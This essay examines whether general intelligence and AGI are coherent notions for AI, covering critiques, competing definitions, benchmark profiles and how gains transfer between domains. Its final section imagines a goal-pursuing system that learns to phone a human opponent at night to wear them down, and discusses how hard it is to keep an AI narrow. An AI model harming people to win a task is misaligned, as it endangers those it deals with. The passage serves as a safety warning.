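Such reports are also likely to exaggerate how close domains are, because an unexpected improvement is more likely to make news than an unexpected lack of improvement. If training in coding greatly improved one distant skill and left nine others unchanged, people would probably hear only about the one that improved. Developers could correct for this by listing the skills they don't intend to train, predicting before training how much each will improve, and publishing all the results.

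## Is general intelligence a coherent and useful notion for AI?

Some critics of general intelligence say the notion is incoherent, so nothing could have it. Others say it makes sense but doesn't help anyone predict what an AI system can do or decide what to build. Athletic ability shows why these complaints need separate answers. It has no exact definition and nobody is good at every sport, yet people can sensibly say a decathlete has more of it than a typical office worker. The notion helps a school guess who would do well in a new team, but it is nearly useless for choosing an Olympic archer.

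General intelligence comes in degrees, while AGI adds a threshold, usually somewhere near the human level. One can therefore reject AGI as a goal and still think that some systems are more general than others. The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless, although he doesn't mean g.

In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, published a detailed case against the notion. It has four premises:

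1. Humans are specialists who can't see their own blind spots, so they are not an example of general intelligence.
2. The No Free Lunch theorem rules out a truly general agent.
3. When resources are limited, specialists outperform generalists.
4. Existing definitions of AGI describe something infeasible, contradict themselves or can't be tested.

They conclude that AI research should stop aiming at AGI and aim instead at systems that adapt quickly to useful tasks.

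### Are humans specialists?

People find it easiest to do what their ancestors needed to do to survive. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks like walking through a cluttered room are easy for people but hard for robots, while tasks like chess are hard for people but easy for computers. Many regard Magnus Carlsen, Goldfeder and colleagues' main example, as the best chess player in history, but a good chess program easily beats him. LeCun, quoted in The Decoder, attributes this to people having too little memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves.

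Hassabis replied that it is amazing people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He also argued that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, so in theory it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

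Neither theoretical argument separates general minds from narrow ones. A cheap laptop is also roughly a Turing machine, but it learns nothing until someone writes a learning program for it. The "tiny sliver" argument does not help either, because it applies to every physical system. Ten yes/no inputs allow 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1,024 possible functions, or about 10^308. If a chimpanzee could learn ten trades and a person a thousand, the person would have a hundred times the chimpanzee's range, even though both would have mastered practically 0% of what is possible.

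Yudkowsky makes the same point with hash functions, which turn any text into a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Someone who picks a long random text and publishes its code can write a trivial program that prints the text. That program solves a problem that a superintelligence could solve only by looking inside the program or tricking someone into revealing the text. So no agent is perfectly general. Humans and chimpanzees share this limit, but Yudkowsky considers it a fallacy to infer that the difference between them is unremarkable.

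Magnus Carlsen's losses to computers show that even the best human plays chess badly by a machine's standard. They are evidence about depth of skill in one domain, not about generality, which is the range of things a system can learn to do. The program that beats Carlsen has a much narrower range than he does, since it can't learn to drive, for example.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that humans can learn some kinds of task much better than others. Nobody can learn to examine thousands of chess positions a second or to navigate by echoes as well as a bat. A mind built differently could learn a range of tasks that only partly overlaps with ours, and is possibly wider. Their stronger claim, that people adapt well only to the kinds of task they evolved for, is hard to reconcile with human success in number theory and rocketry. General intelligence therefore seems coherent as a matter of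 degree, with humans ahead of every other animal but far from the top of the scale.

### Specialists, generalists and shared costs

The No Free Lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible function, but the problems people care about are far more orderly than most of those functions. Goldfeder and colleagues also give a version of the argument that doesn't need the theorem. An agent that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so an agent that concentrates on a few tasks should beat it.

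This argument would be decisive if an agent had to learn each task separately. Suppose instead that a task takes 100 units of training, 90 of which are the same for every task. Learning 100 tasks then takes 90 + 100 × 10 = 1,090 units, compared with 10,000 if the tasks share nothing. The argument therefore gets weaker the closer domains are to each other, and how close they are is the question in dispute.

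Goldfeder and colleagues also cite evidence from outside mathematics. A generalist organism carries traits for several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Training a network on several tasks at once can cause negative transfer. Some large models send each input to a few specialised parts of the network, which they take as an acknowledgement that breadth comes from internal specialisation. They think protein folding and laundry folding should be done by different AIs.

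*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from 2014, illustrates how specialists could win. An AI has social, spatial and scientific ability, each on a scale of 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three, so a weakness in any of them is costly. Suppose that these three designs take equal effort to build:

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
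| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The most lopsided design is the most powerful, even though the formula penalizes imbalance. This result depends entirely on how much effort each ability is assumed to take. If the same effort could achieve 15 in all three abilities, the even design would have a power of 3,375 and be more powerful than both others.

A commenter on the post replied that if building a generalist and letting it specialise were a bad method, it would be hard to explain how people became chemical engineers and programmers.

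A system made of specialised parts need not be a specialist. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human expertise is brittle and tied to particular domains, so an AI with millions of specialised modules should count as generally intelligent too. It replies to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who want AI to do "more with less" by applying compressed ideas across domains. A system of modules and a system that applies shared ideas could score equally well on familiar work. But on a subject that none of the modules covers, a system without shared methods would have to start from scratch.

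The success of AlphaFold and chess programs supports the limited claim that a specialist is often the best choice for one well-defined task. But the broader claim that specialists beat generalists fails as an objection to the coherence of general intelligence, because anyone who makes it must accept that some systems are more general than others.

### The trouble with definitions of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by two choices. The first is whether the system must do the tasks immediately or only be able to learn them. The second is the range of tasks, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Together these choices give eight kinds of definition, each of which can also vary in how well the system must perform.

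Two of the definitions include a way to measure breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses tests of human abilities, and *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues) grades systems by level. Goldfeder and colleagues reject both definitions and the better-known alternatives.

| Source | AGI or intelligence, in brief | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult | Inconsistent, because humans aren't general |
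| Hassabis | Can do nearly any cognitive task that humans can | Inconsistent, because it leaves out non-human and physical tasks |
| Chollet | Acquires new skills efficiently | Inconsistent, because he calls human cognition general only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues | Does a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Infeasible with finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Infeasible, because it covers all computable environments |
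| OpenAI | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Untestable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general", and would disappear if the definitions said "broad" instead. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name the goal of a field, and that believing human intelligence is general has led researchers to try to imitate humans. This is a fair criticism of the goal, but it doesn't show that the definitions contradict themselves.

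The infeasibility objection applies only to the maximum score on Legg and Hutter's measure. No agent that anyone could build will reach that score, but agents could still rank higher or lower on the measure. Similarly, we can say that one car is faster than another even though no object with mass can reach the speed of light.

Testability is the more serious problem, especially for OpenAI's definition. Once AI can do a task for almost nothing, people stop paying much for it, so the set of economically valuable tasks changes as AI improves. But the verdicts on particular definitions involve a good deal of judgement. Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's definition twice in their table, once crediting it to Morris and colleagues, and fault it for a different reason each time.

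Commercial interests make agreement on a definition of AGI less likely. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions come from AI companies and tend to follow the features of each company's own models. It cites Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who suggested that some current models may already be a kind of AGI and said that Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers. Coding at that level is an impressive ability in one domain, but it is little evidence of ability across many domains.

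Expectations also rise as systems improve. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that if he had seen current models seven years earlier, he would probably have called them AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He thinks they still cannot learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. AGI is therefore a coherent notion once someone specifies the tasks, the standard and the test, but people who use the term without doing so may mean different things.

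### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An AI has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure SAI by how quickly the AI acquires new skills. They expect progress to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it, and from world models, which predict the consequences of actions.

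The proposal has an advantage over a fixed list of skills, because a developer can train a system on everything in a published list but can't prepare it for a task nobody has chosen yet. LeCun makes much the same point when he paraphrases the psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that intelligence is what you do when you don't know.

But speed of adaptation across many tasks closely resembles generality. Suppose that system A learns one task in an hour and each of 99 others in 1,000 hours, while system B learns all 100 in ten hours each. A is faster on its best task, but it averages 990 hours per task, compared with ten for B. B must count as closer to SAI, because SAI requires adaptation to *any* task humans can do. That requirement is close to the ordinary meaning of general intelligence as a capacity to learn many domains, with a superhuman standard added. Goldfeder and colleagues say their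 definition is most similar to Chollet's, though they object to his calling it general.

SAI also has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in other definitions. Someone still has to choose the tasks for measuring speed, and they leave open what counts as useful. They would also have to choose a unit of speed. AlphaZero overtook a leading chess program after four hours of training, which is very fast in hours but very slow in games played. A fair test would also have to account for what each system already knew.

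SAI does move the need for generality from the trained model to the learning system. One learning system could produce a separate specialist for each job, as AlphaZero's algorithm did for chess, shogi and Go, so no single trained model would need to be good at everything. This matters a lot to a company choosing what to build. It also means that anyone asking how far apart domains are should ask about the learning system rather than the trained model.

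### Has AI already reached human-level general intelligence?

At the opposite extreme from Goldfeder and colleagues, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models have general intelligence in the same sense as individual people. They start from an informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They consider the view that even humans lack general intelligence coherent but too disconnected from most discussion of AI, so they set it aside. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases. For example, a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

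Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes three tiers in Chen and colleagues' evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

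Several critics object to judging intelligence by behaviour. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that a big enough table could list a good reply to every possible message. Such a table would pass any typed test without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers. Tech Policy Press argues that AI companies design their models to produce the kind of language people take as a sign of thought, which makes that language weaker evidence of thought.

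Maudlin's table shows that giving good answers isn't the same as being intelligent, but it doesn't explain how actual models work. With an alphabet of 30 characters there are about 10^148 possible messages of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no model can be storing a reply to each. Maudlin considers size irrelevant and says that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent. The realistic worry is that a model has memorised something close to a particular test, and researchers can check for that by giving it new problems.

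In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. He would require behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain. No well-understood machine could meet this standard, and people would also fail it if neuroscientists completely explained the brain.

Another philosopher, Daniel Story, finds that Chen and colleagues use their definition inconsistently. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they reject the objection that models have no bodies as human-centred bias and argue that motor skills are separate from intelligence. They could repair the definition by limiting it to tasks that need no body, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but it would then cover less of what humans can do.

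Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the broadest reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of it because developers train for the benchmarks. They describe a comparison in which models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The final verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. This finding is useful because it shows a difference in behaviour and suggests that better tests can detect what ordinary benchmarks miss. Some of their other evidence is weaker, such as estimates from 2023 that AI could reliably do only a small share of the tasks in most jobs, because the systems have changed a great deal since.

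Much of the disagreement is about whether general intelligence means the ability to perform tasks or the ability to learn them. Critics often point out that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in one year. That is true of chess skill, but if general intelligence is the ability to learn, the player who needed one year probably has more of it. A model's existing skills also can't show how fast it would learn something new.

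Even people who defend the notion disagree about where current systems stand. Hassabis said in January 2026 that they were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, accepts that people can call a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 AGI to stress how much more general it is than earlier systems, but he thinks this is confusing because the term usually means an AI more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks.

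### Two ways to measure breadth

Morris and colleagues rate systems on depth (how well they perform) and breadth (how many kinds of task they cover). Their performance levels correspond to percentiles. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports that they rated the leading language models of the time "Emerging AGI", and that no deployed system had reached "Competent AGI". Krakauer describes their verdict as "Competent" narrow AI without any level of genuine AGI. The two descriptions need not conflict, because a model can be competent at a few kinds of task but not at most.

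A single level of general intelligence is a poor summary of a model whose ability varies widely between tasks. For example, a model that beats 95% of people at half of all tasks and only 10% of people at the other half would look nearly superhuman if rated by its best tasks and barely useful if rated by its worst.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a profile of ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and count a total of 100 as AGI. They take these abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a detailed version of the hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They then divide the abilities into narrower ones with sample questions.

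| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models. The score of 57 is for a model from 2025, so it doesn't measure the progress of newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

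GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because it did not retain new information from one session to the next in the way the tests require. Developers can partly make up for this by putting a lot of text in the prompt, such as all the code for a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. One could object that people also make up for poor memories with notebooks. An employer has little reason to care how the system remembers if the workaround is good enough for the job, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the system can keep learning.

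The total also depends on the weights. GPT-5 would score 51 if storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and 63 if storing memories didn't count at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average hides imbalances between abilities, and proposes a score based on their coherence. In the most extreme approach, which multiplies the ten scores together, a single zero would reduce GPT-5's total to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reporting the profile along with the total.

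A score of 100 is also harder to reach than the phrase "a well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery of everything tested, from calculus to musical rhythm. Many graduates would fall short, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. The threshold is therefore demanding for AGI, and it would be a poor test of whether general intelligence is present.

### Do human categories fit machines?

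Psychologists grouped the abilities in Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory mainly by which test scores rise and fall together among people, and the same tests may not belong together for a machine. Which abilities to include is also partly a matter of choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, had listed 16 broad human abilities, and that that paper's ten AI categories leave out six physical or sensory ones.

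GPT-5's results within the ten categories suggest that some of the categories don't suit GPT-5. In hearing and speech, it got full marks for transcribing speech but none for phonetic skills, which include judging whether made-up words like "tref" and "gref" rhyme. In speed, it got full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic but none for the other seven tests. People who can transcribe speech are very rarely unable to hear a rhyme, so these tasks were evidently further apart for GPT-5 than they are for most people.

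Other domains seem closer together for machines than for people, such as the academic subjects that language models learn from the same text. An AI's natural categories may therefore depend more on the form in which it gets information, such as text, images or sound, than on subject.

*AI Evaluation* (2014), an early proposal to evaluate AI by broad abilities instead of particular tasks, points out that the categories of human ability roughly match the subfields of AI, such as reasoning, learning, perception and language. This makes the categories convenient for researchers. But they may match only because AI researchers divided up their work according to human abilities.

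The ten categories are a reasonable checklist of what an educated person can do, however a machine's abilities group together. But treating the score as a distance, so that a model with 57 points has 43 left to go, assumes that domains are equally far apart for machines. Giving a model a new kind of input can add points quickly. Of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4, ten came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing because it could not process images or sound. A better method could add all ten points for storing memories at once, or those points could stay out of reach for years while every other score rises.

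### Inferring untested abilities

If general intelligence is a useful notion for AI, a model's performance on some tasks should help predict its performance on others. Benchmark scores do help. Suppose models' scores on a new benchmark typically differ from the average by 20 points. If we know a model's score on another benchmark that correlates with the new one at 0.79, the average correlation in Zhu's data, the typical prediction error falls to 20 × √(1 − 0.79²), or about 12 points. That is a real improvement, but 12 points can still separate a system that is safe to rely on from one that isn't.

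Such predictions are least reliable for new kinds of task. GPT-5.5 scored 85% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 0.43% on the game-like environments of ARC-AGI-3, so a prediction that assumed the puzzles measured general skill at abstract reasoning would have been badly wrong about the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one common failure, the model correctly understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the whole environment worked.

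Within months, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same test, so the large gap between the two tests did not last. A low score on an unusual test is good evidence that a particular model lacks an ability, but it is a poor guide to whether later models will lack it too.

How dangerous a system is depends more on its skill in the relevant domain than on whether it counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI and note that some strategically important AI could arrive before it. The 2014 forum post likewise suggested that the most dangerous AI might have minimal general intelligence but an overwhelming advantage in one area. A government that waited for AGI before taking precautions could easily be too late.

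### Forecasting how gains will spread

Two forecasters might agree that models will gain 40 points on coding tests next year and that no one will train them specifically on law. If one thinks 80% of the gain carries over to law and the other thinks 10%, they will predict gains of 32 and 4 points in law. Agreeing on a definition of AGI would not settle their disagreement, because they would still need to know how much training in coding improves performance in law. In experiments so far, the amount of transfer has varied widely between pairs of domains.

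Breadth is still useful for forecasting economic effects. Todd defends the human level as a threshold because an AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a project takes people 100 days and AI can do some of the work almost instantly. If AI can do 90% of the work, the project still takes ten days. If it can do 99%, the project takes one day, and an AI that can do all of the work no longer has to wait for people. Automating the last few percent can therefore speed up the project by a much larger factor than automating the first 90%, even though the abilities required would barely change an average score across domains.

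This gives the human level some practical importance without making it a natural boundary among possible minds. The threshold would also differ between jobs, since a translator's work requires fewer abilities than a surgeon's. A forecast about a particular occupation should start with the tasks in that occupation that AI still can't do.

### Keeping an AI narrow

Yudkowsky imagines a proposal to solve AI safety by building an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things. The plan would fail if the good and bad things were as close as blue cars and red cars. The notion of general intelligence is useful here mainly as a warning that two domains may be closer than they look. Filtering the training data can keep detailed facts about pathogens out of a model, but probably not skills such as planning or persuasion.

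Pursuing a task can also lead a system beyond its original domain. AlphaGo could not learn about phones or sleep, but a system that learned new domains while trying to win might discover that phoning its human opponent at night would make them easier to beat.

Checking what a system knows at release is therefore not enough for a developer who wants to keep it narrow. GPT-5 could not store long-term memories, which limited how much it could learn in use, although it could still look things up and keep notes in its prompt. Many developers would like to give later models a lasting memory. If they do, a model that was narrow when tested may not stay narrow.
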